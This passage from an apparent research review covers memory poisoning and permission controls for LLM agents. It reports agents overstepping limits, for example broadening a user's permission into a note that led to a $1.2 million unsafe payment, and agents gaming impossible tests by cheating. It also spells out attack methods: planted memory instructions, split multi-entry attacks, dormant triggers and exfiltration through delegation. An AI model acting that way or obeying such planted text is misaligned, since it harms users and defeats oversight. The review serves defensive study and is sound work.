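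In 500 of the 700 test cases, the false memory was about what the assistant says, such as which brand it favors. In the other 200, it was about what an agent does, such as where it uploads files. GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in 99.8% of the first group and 91.5% of the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved it in 64.2% and 6.5%.

Some assistants leave writing memories to a separate program. In the tests, this program received only the user's question and the assistant's reply, so the false memory could be saved only if it first appeared in the reply. That reduced GPT-5.5's rates to 75.0% and 46.5%. The rate also depended on which model the separate program used. Across all six assistants, it was 24.3% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 63.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

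The researchers also repeated some of the simulated attacks by hand on the real websites. Out of 25 cases on each site, the attacks worked in 24 on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. These results show that the method carries over to real products, but they don't measure how often a new attack would work, because the researchers repeated only attacks that had succeeded in the simulation.

The study's most striking figure is that the models acted on a false memory in 60–89% of cases. This is a conditional rate. It applies to agents that have already received the memory, when the user's new request is closely related to it. The end-to-end rate also counts the attacks that failed earlier:

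$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{written}) \cdot P(\text{recalled} \mid \text{written}) \cdot P(\text{used} \mid \text{recalled}).$$

The table covers 100 attacks per model on an agent's actions, with a separate model selecting relevant memories. The last column comes from another 100 attacks, in which the later request had little to do with the false memory.

| Model | Written | Then recalled | Then acted on | Acted on, unrelated request |
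|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81 | 73 | 63 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79 | 78 | 65 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65 | 63 | 60 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83 | 81 | 66 | 3 |

When the researchers tested the later stages separately, Sonnet acted on 60% of the false memories in its context. But only 3 of 100 attacks succeeded from start to finish, because Sonnet saved so few false memories. The 60% rate is still the relevant one if Sonnet shares a memory store with a model that saves them more often.

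How closely the memory related to the later request made the largest difference. A false preference about file uploads looks like useful background when the user asks the agent to export a file, but the agent can easily ignore it when the user asks about something else.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried to prevent false memory writes with prompts. A plain warning in the system prompt reduced the rate of false memories about the assistant's behavior to zero for Gemini but only to 94.6% for GPT-5.5. A second warning, which software refined through repeated testing, reduced the rate to 6.2% or less for all six models. With this warning, the models still tried to save the memory in 419 of 420 direct requests from users. When the researchers adapted the attack to this defense, the rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6% for Kimi but stayed at zero for Sonnet and Gemini.

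Another approach uses activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal state as it processes a document. On six open-weight models, the best single-layer probes ranked a random poisoned document above a random harmless one 93–99% of the time (AUROC 0.93–0.99). That is promising for probes trained on only 125 documents, each in clean and poisoned versions. But poisoned documents are rare in ordinary use, so even a probe with a high AUROC could raise many more false alarms than true ones. Users of closed models also can't run probes themselves because they have no access to the internal state.

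### When nobody plants anything

The vendor agent saved a note that could lead it to repeat an unauthorized payment, even though no attacker was involved. Some memory systems prioritize entries associated with completed tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that this favors those entries whether or not they are safe. Such a system would prioritize the vendor agent's note because the vendors were paid.

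In *MemEvoBench*, Xie, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied how misleading experience accumulates in an agent's memory. In one example, an agent remembers that coffee relieved a user's headache, collects several similar memories and eventually recommends a dangerous amount of coffee. Each test case begins with a mixture of correct and misleading memories. The agent then handles three related requests, and the system adds each response to the memory. Only some of the test conditions need an attacker.

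| Condition | Source of the problem | Attacker needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading memories (108 question-and-answer cases) | Missing warnings, overgeneralized successes, repeated bad advice | No, although an attacker could plant the same entries |
| Noisy tool results (83 workflow cases) | Planted instructions, or more private data than the task needs | Only for the planted instructions |
| Biased feedback, added to either group | A simulated user who praises shortcuts and criticizes caution | No |
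| No memory | None in the memory | No |

The misleading memories had a large effect on the question-and-answer cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers in 21.2–32.3% of cases without memory, depending on the round, and in 55.0–67.0% with the mixed memory. The judge was strict and could count an answer as unsafe just for leaving out a warning. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

This comparison shows that bad memories do harm, but not that the harm grows, because the researchers supplied the misleading entries at the start and no condition begins with a clean memory that then deteriorates. The best evidence of growth comes from the biased feedback. In the first round, the nine models averaged 76.2% unsafe answers with or without it. By the third, they averaged 85.5% with it and 75.2% without, so a user's approval of shortcuts was enough to make later answers less safe.

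The workflow results are much weaker evidence of accumulation. Qwen3-32B's rate of unsafe actions rose from 77.1% in the first round to 89.2% in the third with memory, but it also rose from 78.3% to 89.2% without memory, so the later requests were probably harder.

Ordinary use can also change what an agent has stored about its own permissions. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) simulated everyday conversations with OpenClaw, a personal agent, and scored how much changes in its memory files weakened limits on authorization, tool use and autonomy. With GPT-5.4, the average score was 5.47 after routine conversations and 5.03–5.96 after versions with a planted instruction. The score doesn't measure how the agent later acts on the stored text.

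In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) measured how agents acted after a memory write. They first gave the agents small, harmless coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, the user replied that it didn't need to keep asking. The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for later sessions. In one note, it wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

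The agents then faced simulated tasks with much higher stakes, where asking the user or running a check would have revealed a problem. Without memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 acted unsafely in less than 1% of cases. With their own notes, Sonnet did so in 66–81% of cases and Opus in 35–58%. The permission in those notes came from coding chores, but it affected everyday tasks about as much as coding tasks. In one example, the agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

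Part of the problem is that agents write notes that are broader than the original instructions, as were 93.0% of the 599 notes in one comparison. The way agents read past records also contributes. When they received the full transcript of the chore instead of a note, they still acted unsafely in 10–60% of cases, even though the transcript contained exactly what the user had said and when.

Saved procedures can cause the same kind of harm. In another experiment, agents correctly updated outdated software tests in ten sessions and kept notes on how to do it. Liang and colleagues then gave them tasks from ImpossibleBench, where the tests contradict the specification and an agent can pass only by cheating. With the notes, Opus 4.8's cheating rate rose from 29% to 74%, while the newer Fable 5's rate hardly changed.

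In all these experiments, the harness loaded the memory automatically, so the rates don't measure the recall stage. When the user asks for a payment, a system that recalls only related entries might never load a note about deleting a to-do file, but one that keeps such notes in a core memory like Letta's would load it every time.

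## Can harmful memories be stopped when written, stored or recalled?

The outsider's false claim about invoice copies went through several stages before it did any harm, and a developer could add a check at each one. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, organize defenses by these stages and find that defenses at recall are the most developed. The checks differ mainly in the information available to them.

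| Point of intervention | What the check has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to write | The proposed entry, often its source and the existing memory | Later requests, and later entries that may combine with this one |
| Recording the source | The channel through which the text arrived | Whether the text is true |
| Separating trusted from untrusted entries | The source label | Whether an untrusted entry is useful or a trusted one is wrong |
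| Checking at recall | The entry, and usually the user's new request | Often the text the entry came from |
| Restricting actions | The exact tool call | Who chose its arguments, unless the labels have survived |
| Deleting or restoring | Evidence that an entry is bad | Often, which other entries came from it |

### How text gets into memory

Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. An agent may obey an explicit instruction to remember something, or follow a standing policy in its system prompt to save whatever seems relevant. It may also condense a long conversation into notes (compaction), and some agents turn a finished task into a reusable procedure (a skill). Only the first channel requires a command in the text. In the other three, the model decides what to keep, so an attacker only has to make the text look worth keeping.

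Their benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 test cases across six classes of attack. The researchers tested two personal agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, running on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. They checked whether the planted text reached memory, then made a related request in a new session to see whether the text influenced the agent. The "used" rates below cover only cases in which the text reached memory.

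| Attack class | OpenClaw: written | Used | Start to finish | Hermes: written | Used | Start to finish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Command that waits for a common reply, such as "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Claim repeated so that it survives compaction | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
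| False fact that fits the saving policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Task designed to produce a harmful skill | Not supported | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |

Across the five attack classes that apply to both agents, about 5% of attacks succeeded on OpenClaw and 44% on Hermes. Hermes has a looser saving policy and compacts its memory sooner, so it stores more of the planted text. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, much as Letta does with its core memory. OpenClaw recalls an entry only if the agent searches its memory.

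On average, Hermes wrote about twice as many of the planted entries as OpenClaw and used them nearly four times as often. Loading memories automatically may therefore matter more than letting the agent write them freely, although the researchers did not change one setting at a time. An agent that has to search for its memories, as OpenClaw does, will probably miss some good ones too, but the researchers did not measure how useful each agent's memory was.

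Detectors built for prompt injection caught only some attacks. PromptArmor, the best of the four tested, missed 15.6% of attacks with obvious signals and 57.5% of those that resembled ordinary content, and it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. Dash and colleagues recommend narrower saving policies, source labels and compaction that filters out untrusted text, but they tested none of these.

### Filters that decide what to write

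Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested such filters on 1,227 attacks at three levels of difficulty:

- **L1** is a single harmful entry, such as a false notice that a company's software service has moved to the attacker's address.
- **L2** splits the harm over several entries. The attacker mentions on separate occasions that there are two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and what its address is.
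- **L3** is an entry that stays inactive until a particular situation arises, such as an instruction to send the attacker a hidden copy of the month-end financial report.

The table shows how often the agent later did what the attacker wanted, averaged over ten models.

| Defense | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check against trusted memories | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
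| Language model as judge | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| PromptGuard, an injection detector | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Cleaning entries before storage | 8.4% | 29.8% | 37.0% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources at recall | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combination of consistency check, novelty filter and source ranking | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The L2 attacks pass because a filter judges entries one at a time. When entry $m_i$ arrives, the filter computes a verdict

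$$f(m_i, M_{i-1}),$$

where $M_{i-1}$ is the memory so far. The harm depends on a later request $q$ and on which entries the system recalls together, and neither is known yet. Nothing is wrong with a note that a company has two environments. Only when the agent recalls it alongside the other two notes does it conclude that it should deploy to the attacker's address.

An L3 entry may likewise have no effect on the next hundred tasks. Testing the agent just after the write would reveal nothing unless the test happened to include the trigger.

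Calling L2 and L3 structural blind spots of write-time filters, as Gao and colleagues do, is a little too strong for their own examples. The last L2 note contains the attacker's address, and the L3 note openly tells the agent to send a report to an outsider. A judge that checks who may set such a rule could reject it. The language-model judge reduced successful L3 attacks by 75%, about as much as L1 attacks (73%) and more than L2 attacks (57%). L3 success rates remain high partly because those attacks worked so well without a defense.

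The bigger doubt is what the filters cost. The consistency check gives each new entry a risk score,

$$r = 0.45a + 0.35s + 0.20u,$$

where $a$ measures shared wording with a trusted memory, $s$ a mismatch in a detail such as an address, and $u$ words such as "replace" or "switch". It rejects anything above 0.58. An entry with the full score for mismatch and update wording is already at 0.55, so a slight overlap is enough for rejection. A genuine notice that the service has moved would score the same as the attacker's.

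The reported accuracy on clean tasks doesn't reflect this problem. It fell only from 94.4% to 93.7% with the consistency check, but the memory in those runs held only starting records, which this filter admits without checking. Gao and colleagues also tested rejecting every new entry. Attacks then worked in 3.7% of cases, but agents correctly answered only 2.2% of questions that depended on a legitimate update. Gao and colleagues don't report accuracy on such questions for the other filters.

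Plain lies are even harder to stop. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) added 360 false statements to an agent's memory, about 1.2% of its entries. One claimed that the user had 15 Spotify playlists instead of the true 20. The memory software, which Karunanidhi's company develops, detects 83.2% of indirect prompt injections on another test but rejected none of the 360 lies. The agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85.0% to 30.0%. A check for contradictions might flag the conflict between 15 and 20, but the text alone would not show whether the user had deleted five playlists.

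### Recording the source and using it

Since an entry's text may not reveal that it is harmful, many defenses record its provenance, or where it came from. The software has to do this when the entry is written, because a summary in the agent's own words no longer shows its source. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this loss of the source laundering. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore proposes basing an entry's authority on the platform's records, regardless of the summary's wording.

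*SMSR* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for recording a memory's source early. It proves that no fixed filter can guarantee protection against an attacker with unlimited attempts if the filter judges only content at recall. The proof assumes that the attacker can always write fluent text that closely matches the user's request. This worst-case result does not show how often such filters fail in practice.

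Source labels also don't help when the user is the source. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, agents noted down overly broad permissions from the user's own sessions, so a source label would mark those permissions as trusted.

Even correct labels are hard to use well. Karunanidhi's software ranks entries by a weighted sum that includes

$$w_s \cdot \text{similarity} + w_t \cdot \text{trust},$$

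where similarity measures how closely an entry matches the request. Trust is 0 for untrusted sources and 0.7 for the user's own conversations. If all else is equal, a trusted entry ranks above an untrusted one only when the untrusted entry's advantage in similarity is smaller than

$$\frac{0.7\,w_t}{w_s}.$$

With the default weights ($w_t = 0.15$, $w_s = 0.60$), this margin is 0.175. The lies repeated the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, larger than the margin. The defense therefore had almost no effect, and accuracy was 31.7%. Raising $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowering $w_s$ to 0.45 widened the margin to 0.544 and increased accuracy to 47.5%.

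Karunanidhi then removed the lies and labeled the genuine evidence as untrusted, as might happen if the answer had come from a website. With the stronger setting, accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%, because the system never recalled the evidence. An attacker could therefore hide true information without lying, by getting it labeled as untrusted.

Karunanidhi concludes that no weight would work, though the experiments tried only two, and proposes limiting the share of recalled entries that may come from untrusted sources. This limit is untested and might not keep the lies out. They filled only three of the 15 recalled entries (20%), so the limit would have to be below 20% to exclude any of them. Even then, any places left for untrusted entries would go to the best matches, and a lie had ranked first for every question.

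Trust scores can also depend on information that an agent in real use doesn't have. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a score based partly on checking an entry against the correct answers in the test dataset.

### Checking at recall

A check at recall can use the current request, which wasn't available when the memory was written. The search for relevant memories already acts as a filter. In Gao and colleagues' tests of the memory system Mem0 with 500 stored records, attacks succeeded in about 21% of cases when Mem0 searched by meaning alone and in 39–43% when it also matched keywords. Searching by meaning alone also gave better answers on clean tasks.

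Ranking less trusted sources lower reduced L2 attacks from 51.7% to 17.0%, a far larger drop than for the other attacks. This is probably because an L2 attack needs several entries at once, and the system recalled only three per request. Pushing out one of those entries can break the attack, whereas an L1 or L3 attack needs only one entry to be recalled.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested how such checks affect ordinary use by running four defenses on five long conversations that contained no attack. A language model that screened each message before storage blocked 0.4% of them. When the same model screened entries at recall, it dropped 2.2%, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory as a result. A reviewer examined 50 of the dropped entries, with Bhowmik deciding four unclear cases, and found that only two had been dropped for good reason. Another 26 were relevant to the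 question, but a correct answer became wrong in only three of those cases.

Neither check measurably reduced accuracy, though the experiment could have missed a loss of a few points. The checks added only 1.5% and 3.0% to the number of tokens processed. But the recall check had little information to work with, because it received neither the question nor the message the memory came from. Bhowmik suggests supplying both but has not tested this. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) describes a similar check, in which a language model compares each entry with the current request and keeps instructions only if they come from a trusted source.

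A-MemGuard, a defense in the survey by Lin and colleagues, has the model reason separately from several related memories and treats disagreement among the resulting conclusions as a warning. This could expose a single false preference about invoices. It would probably work less well after a few months, when the agent's own records of sending "the usual copy" agree with the false entry.

### Restricting what a recalled entry may trigger

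The system can also let the agent read a doubtful entry but restrict how the agent acts on it. When the agent is about to send an invoice to the outside address, the software looks up where that address came from. If the only source is an outsider's email, the software asks the manager before the invoice is sent. This check doesn't require anyone to recognize the entry as false.

The survey describes several versions. MemLineage keeps signed records of how entries were derived and checks them before sensitive actions, but its guarantee holds only if the system rates each important link in the chain as influential enough to count. Louck objects that it also never lets legitimate information from untrusted sources support an action. Louck's design ties an entry's authority to its authenticated origin and lets such information gain authority through explicit endorsement. According to Karunanidhi,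 Louck reports no successful attacks and no loss of legitimate use. The design still depends on the software labeling origins correctly.

PerMIT, also in the survey, has the user confirm an exact value for a particular tool. The manager would approve one address for sending invoices, and that approval would not extend to payments.

Restricting tool calls does not prevent harm in the answer itself. An agent may give the wrong number of playlists, or the wrong dose of a medicine, without calling any tool.

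### Removing an entry after the agent has summarized it

Suppose the manager discovers the false preference in January. By then, the agent's memory contains four entries about invoices:

- **A**, from the outsider's email: "The manager wants outgoing invoices copied to this address."
- **B**, written after the agent had recalled A: "Sent the November invoice, with the usual copy."
- **D**, from the manager: "Invoices go out on the first of the month."
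- **S**, a summary of the other three: "Send invoices on the first of the month, with a copy to the outside address."

| Remedy | Does the copying stop? | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete A | No, S still contains the instruction | Only A |
| Delete A and everything derived from it (B and S) | Yes | The record that the November invoice went out |
| Delete A, B and S, then write new versions from D and the original logs | Yes, if the logs are clean or the system excludes the email | Little, but it takes time and requires the logs |
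| Restore the memory from before the email arrived | Yes | Everything the agent has learned since, possibly including D |

Rewriting is the best remedy here, but the system has to identify B and S as depending on A. It can do this only if it recorded which entries were in the model's context each time it wrote a new one. None of the remedies recovers the invoices the outsider has already received.

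The survey covers LinEra, a system by Ameur and colleagues that keeps such a record and makes everything derived from a deleted source unreadable. Removing a bad entry this way loses much less useful memory when each summary covers less text. When the agent summarized whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns erased 73.0% of the derived memories, compared with 3.8% when each summary covered four turns. Before any rewriting, the score for answering questions about the conversations fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with the long summaries, but only from 31.8 to 30.7 with the short ones.

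Skills have the same problem. The survey reports that when Linfang Shang and colleagues removed harmful skills from a self-improving agent, the agent regained little of its lost performance. Removing every skill derived from the harmful ones restored more of it, but not all.

Deletion can work well when the exact records to remove are known. After Gao and colleagues deleted the records they had planted and repeated the search, 90.5–96.4% of the corrupted answers became correct. An administrator, unlike the researchers, would first have to find the planted records.

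Restoring an old copy of the memory avoids the search but can bring back information the user has since asked the agent to delete. Lin and colleagues therefore propose that restoring a memory should keep all later deletions and access changes in effect. This is one of five requirements. The others cover authorizing writes, tracing sources, limiting who can recall an entry and verifying deletion. The researchers specify how to measure each requirement but have not yet tested a system against the full set.

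## How far can permissions fixed in advance limit the damage?

An instruction such as "always ask before deleting" works only if the model follows it, and a model that has misjudged the situation or read an attacker's text may not. Developers can instead put the rule in separate software between the model and its tools. The model proposes a call, and the software runs or refuses it according to rules that nothing in the model's context can change. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) argues that this makes prompt injection partly a permissions problem. An agent that has no way to contact outsiders can't send them documents, whatever an attacker writes into its context.

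### A policy for the vendor payments

The usual starting point is least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. A sandbox applies this principle to everything a program does on a machine. If Shumer's agent had been able to write only to its project folder, the deletion command would have failed everywhere else. An allowlist names the tools, programs or addresses an agent may use and blocks all others.

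Neither is precise enough for the vendor payments, because drafting and sending use the same tool and the same bank. That distinction requires a policy on the tool's arguments, such as this one:

| Proposed call | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read a file | Allow in the November invoices folder |
| Query the accounts database | Allow lookups, refuse changes |
| Start a sub-agent | Allow, under these same rules |
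| Create a payment, "submit" set to false | Allow if the account number matches the database and the total stays within €12,240 |
| Create a payment, "submit" set to true | Ask the manager |
| Anything else | Refuse |

The policy stops the unauthorized transfer regardless of why the agent attempts it or what the orchestrator told the sub-agent. Its last line also blocks the memory note that would have recommended the same process for December.

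Developers have to add such rules themselves. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) drew up eight requirements for controlling agents' permissions and found that three popular frameworks for building agents (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) meet none of them by default. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to tools, meets some of them, most only partly. Dantuluri and Sundi ran an agent only in LangGraph and judged the others from their code or specification. Users can also loosen the rules, as those who ran Codex with full access did.

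### The confused deputy and the narrowing grant

If a hidden instruction in an invoice makes an agent pay an attacker, the agent is what security researchers call a confused deputy, a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The danger grows when an orchestrator gives a sub-agent all of its own permissions, because an attacker can then exploit those permissions by tricking any agent in the chain.

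Attenuated capabilities limit this. A capability is an unforgeable token that states what its holder may do. "Attenuated" means that the holder can pass on a narrower version but never a wider one. Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, apply the idea to agents with grants that cover a purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and a depth, which is the number of further handoffs allowed. For the vendor payments, the grants might look like this:

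| Dimension | The manager's own authority | Orchestrator's grant | Sub-agent's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | All the firm's business | payments/november | payments/november/draft |
| Data labels | All | Invoices, payment details | Payment details |
| Operations | All | Read, draft, delegate | Draft |
| Destinations | Any | The bank's draft queue, the manager | The bank's draft queue |
| Depth | No limit | 1 | 0 |

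A trusted program, not the model, turns the manager's request into the orchestrator's grant. When the orchestrator delegates, the software compares the proposed grant (marked with a prime) with the orchestrator's own and creates it only if

$$p' \preceq p, \quad L' \subseteq L, \quad O' \subseteq O, \quad S' \subseteq S, \quad d' < d.$$

Here $p$ is the purpose, $L$ the labels, $O$ the operations, $S$ the destinations and $d$ the depth, while $\preceq$ means "is the same as or part of". If the orchestrator tries to give the sub-agent permission to send money, the software blocks this because "send" is missing from the orchestrator's own operations. The sub-agent can't start a helper because its depth is 0. If the manager cancels the task, the software revokes the orchestrator's grant and every grant derived from it. This stops a sub-agent that was still waiting in a queue.

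Tran-Truong and colleagues tested two small open-weight models on 45 attacks across five office workflows. One model proposed the attacker's action in 42 cases and the other in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked all of these actions. But every attack needed a permission missing from the grant, so any correct permission check would have blocked them too.

A harder set of 26 attacks included many that stayed within the agent's granted permissions. DelegateGuard and a plain allowlist each let three through. In ten further cases, the agent either acted after the user had canceled the task or sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. The allowlist permitted all ten, while DelegateGuard blocked them.

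The three leaks all happened in a code review workflow, where the agent's job is to post a comment that outsiders can read. Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no grant of this kind can prevent them. The software checks the holder, purpose, label, operation and destination, but not the text, so if it allows a harmless comment, it must also allow an otherwise identical request whose comment contains a secret. A filter that searched the text for secrets stopped every leak but also blocked four of five legitimate tasks.

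The grant itself can also be too broad or too narrow. Adding a single outside address for convenience let 30 of the 45 attacks succeed. MasDrift found that policies that were narrowed at each handoff blocked work the user wanted.

### Checking a request against earlier actions

DelegateGuard does not consider what data an agent has already read when it judges a request. Muruaga's system does. It runs six checks outside the model and refuses the request if any of them fails:

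1. **Identity:** the request comes from a known agent in the chain of delegation.
2. **Scope:** the action fits the agent's grant, stays within budgets such as a maximum number of irreversible actions, and completes no forbidden combination.
3. **Context:** the request belongs to this task and this version of the policy, so nobody can reuse an old one.
4. **Approval:** if the action has a high impact, someone has approved exactly this action.
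5. **Evidence:** the log is available to record the action.
6. **Intent:** the action fits the task that the user declared at the start.

To detect combinations, the software assigns every tool to an action type and records which types the agent has used in the session. If $E$ is the set of types used so far and $X$ the set of forbidden pairs, it refuses an action of type $b$ whenever

$$\{a, b\} \in X \quad \text{for some } a \in E.$$

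If the software forbids combining "read confidential data" with "send to an outsider", an agent that has done one can't do the other. The rule ignores order, so it also stops an agent from reading a confidential file after sending an outsider an unrelated email. To block thefts that take several stages, the software can forbid longer sequences of actions, where order does matter.

The cleaning agent from the earlier example has to read the supplier file and email the cleaning company, so banning that pair of actions would block the whole task. Muruaga lets the declared task exempt a pair, but that exemption would also allow the email that reveals the €2,300 limit.

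The evaluation has 3,154 test instances from six sets, two of which draw on the same AgentDojo tasks. In one set of 1,054 attacks, the software stopped all 544 attempts to steal data but let through 60.4% of the 510 attempts at direct harm, because these needed only one permitted action. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded. The protection therefore depends on someone having identified every dangerous pair.

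Muruaga also inserted the attacker's call directly into 609 AgentDojo runs to simulate an attacker who controls the model. Data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the domain, to zero. Destructive actions fell from 38.6% to 4.0%, and manipulation, such as false calendar entries, fell from 90.5% to 12.1%.

The checks are fast, with 99% taking 0.24 milliseconds or less on an idle laptop. Their main drawback is that fewer tasks get finished. Across 949 pairings of a task with an attack, the share of user tasks completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve such actions.

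How much the session history contributes is less clear. In Muruaga's comparison with Progent, an older tool that enforces handwritten rules on individual tool calls, both tools stopped every attack in the domains compared, and agents completed about as many tasks with either one. The history also covers only one session. An agent could read confidential data and save it to memory in one session, then send it out in the next, without completing a forbidden pair in either.

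### A broker for credentials

All these checks depend on the software identifying which agent is making the request. That did not happen in the PocketOS deletion, where the hosting provider accepted a token that someone had created for a different job.

Dantuluri and Sundi address this with a broker, a program that issues each agent a short-lived, signed token tied to that agent's identity. The broker issues a new token with narrower permissions at every handoff and checks the token at every tool call. A token copied from an unrelated file would be useless to an agent with a different identity, if the service accepts only the broker's tokens.

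In tests, the broker blocked a confused-deputy attack, a stolen token, an attempt to gain extra permissions and a compromised sub-agent. It also withstood 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Across 2,000 simulated handoffs, a compromised sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 of 8,100 actions, compared with all of them when it inherited the orchestrator's credential.

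These results mainly confirm that the program does what its design specifies. Random forgeries should fail whenever tokens are properly signed. The 8,100 is the size of the simulated environment, and the 1.5 is the average size of the subtasks the researchers assigned. They tested no live model and did not measure how many legitimate tasks agents could finish. A stolen token worked for an attacker who could also imitate the victim's identity. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells a related product. They have not released the broker's code, so others can't easily repeat the tests.

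### CaMeL: planning before reading

A grant limits which actions an agent may take but not what influences its choice among them. CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates the two. A planning model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and it writes the whole plan as a short program before anyone opens an untrusted file. For the vendor payments, the plan could be:

```
invoices = read_file("november_invoices")
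bills = quarantined_model("List vendors and amounts", invoices)
for bill in bills:
    account = query_database(bill.vendor)
    create_payment(account, bill.amount, submit=False)
```

A separate program, the interpreter, runs the plan and stores each result as a variable that the planning model never sees. A second, quarantined model reads the invoices and extracts the amounts, but it has no tools. The tiny print on an invoice might cause this model to return a wrong amount or an extra bill, and an extra bill would add a draft payment. But the print can't change "submit" to true or trigger a tool that the plan leaves out, because the plan is already fixed.

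Since a wrong value can still do harm, CaMeL also tracks the flow of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks these tags against security policies at every tool call. CaMeL can therefore distinguish the two identical emails to the cleaning company. A €2,300 figure from the supplier file would be tagged to stay inside the firm, while the same figure from the manager's request would not.

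The protection can fail when one agent hands work to another. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) protected three agents with CaMeL and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction hidden in the applicant database told agents to email the data to an outsider. The instruction never reached the orchestrator's planning model, but the plan pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into a message to the next agent. That agent's planning model treated the message as its user's request and added the email to its plan.

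The multi-CaMeL defense gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains tool output. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent had its own CaMeL, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. These figures are averages across models that differed widely. Without any defense, 36.1% of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5.

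Peters-Gill and colleagues also provide the latest measurement, from October 2026, of how CaMeL affects task completion. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for the strongest two. Tasks are harder under these systems partly because the planning model has to write code for tool outputs it hasn't seen. To get reasonable performance, the researchers had to describe the format of every tool's output in advance.

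The full drop in task completion is probably larger, because these agents ran without any security policies. In tests for *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL blocked every attack with policies on but completed far fewer tasks. With policies off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded on the model MiMo-v2.5. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defenses and found that CaMeL was the most effective overall but reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of five models. Progent reduced it by at most 7 points.

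### When a permitted action is still unwanted

The main objection to all these systems is that rules cannot express everything a user means. An agent told to "clean up old branches" needs permission to delete branches. A rule can protect the main branch or limit the number of deletions, but it cannot determine which branches this user considers old.

Some requests let a document decide everything the agent does. One task in the LLMbda tests asked CaMeL to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every available tool, so the file's author could still choose the calls. Progent handles many such requests by allowing only read-only tools. This stops the attacker, but presumably also stops the agent from doing what the user asked.

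Some unwanted actions get through for a simpler reason, which is that somebody wrote the rules badly. AutoSpec, the system that Ma and colleagues built, corrects rules from experience. It takes an expert's rules and a set of runs that people have labeled safe or unsafe, finds the runs the rules misjudge, and looks for conditions that separate missed dangers from false alarms. For example, a rule that blocks every destructive command may become

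$$\text{block}(e) = \text{destructive}(e) \land \neg\,\text{temporary file}(e),$$

where $e$ is an event in the run. People can still read and edit the result.

AutoSpec's tests used 291 runs and scored the rules by F1, which combines the share of alarms that were correct and the share of unsafe runs caught into a score of at most 1. For agents that execute code, F1 rose from 0.698 to 0.980 and false alarms fell from 31 to 2. For simulated household robots, F1 rose from 0.493 to 0.933, but that result covers all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, apparently including those used to revise the rules. A test on tasks held back from the revision is a better guide to how the rules perform on new tasks, and there F1 was 0.957 for code and 0.842 for robots.

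These are good results for small sets of rules, though the researchers generated the safe code runs to avoid triggering security conditions, which may have made them easier to recognize. AutoSpec can only combine conditions that a programmer has already defined, 16 to 24 in each domain. It can't use a condition such as "the user would consider this branch old", because nobody knows how to program it.

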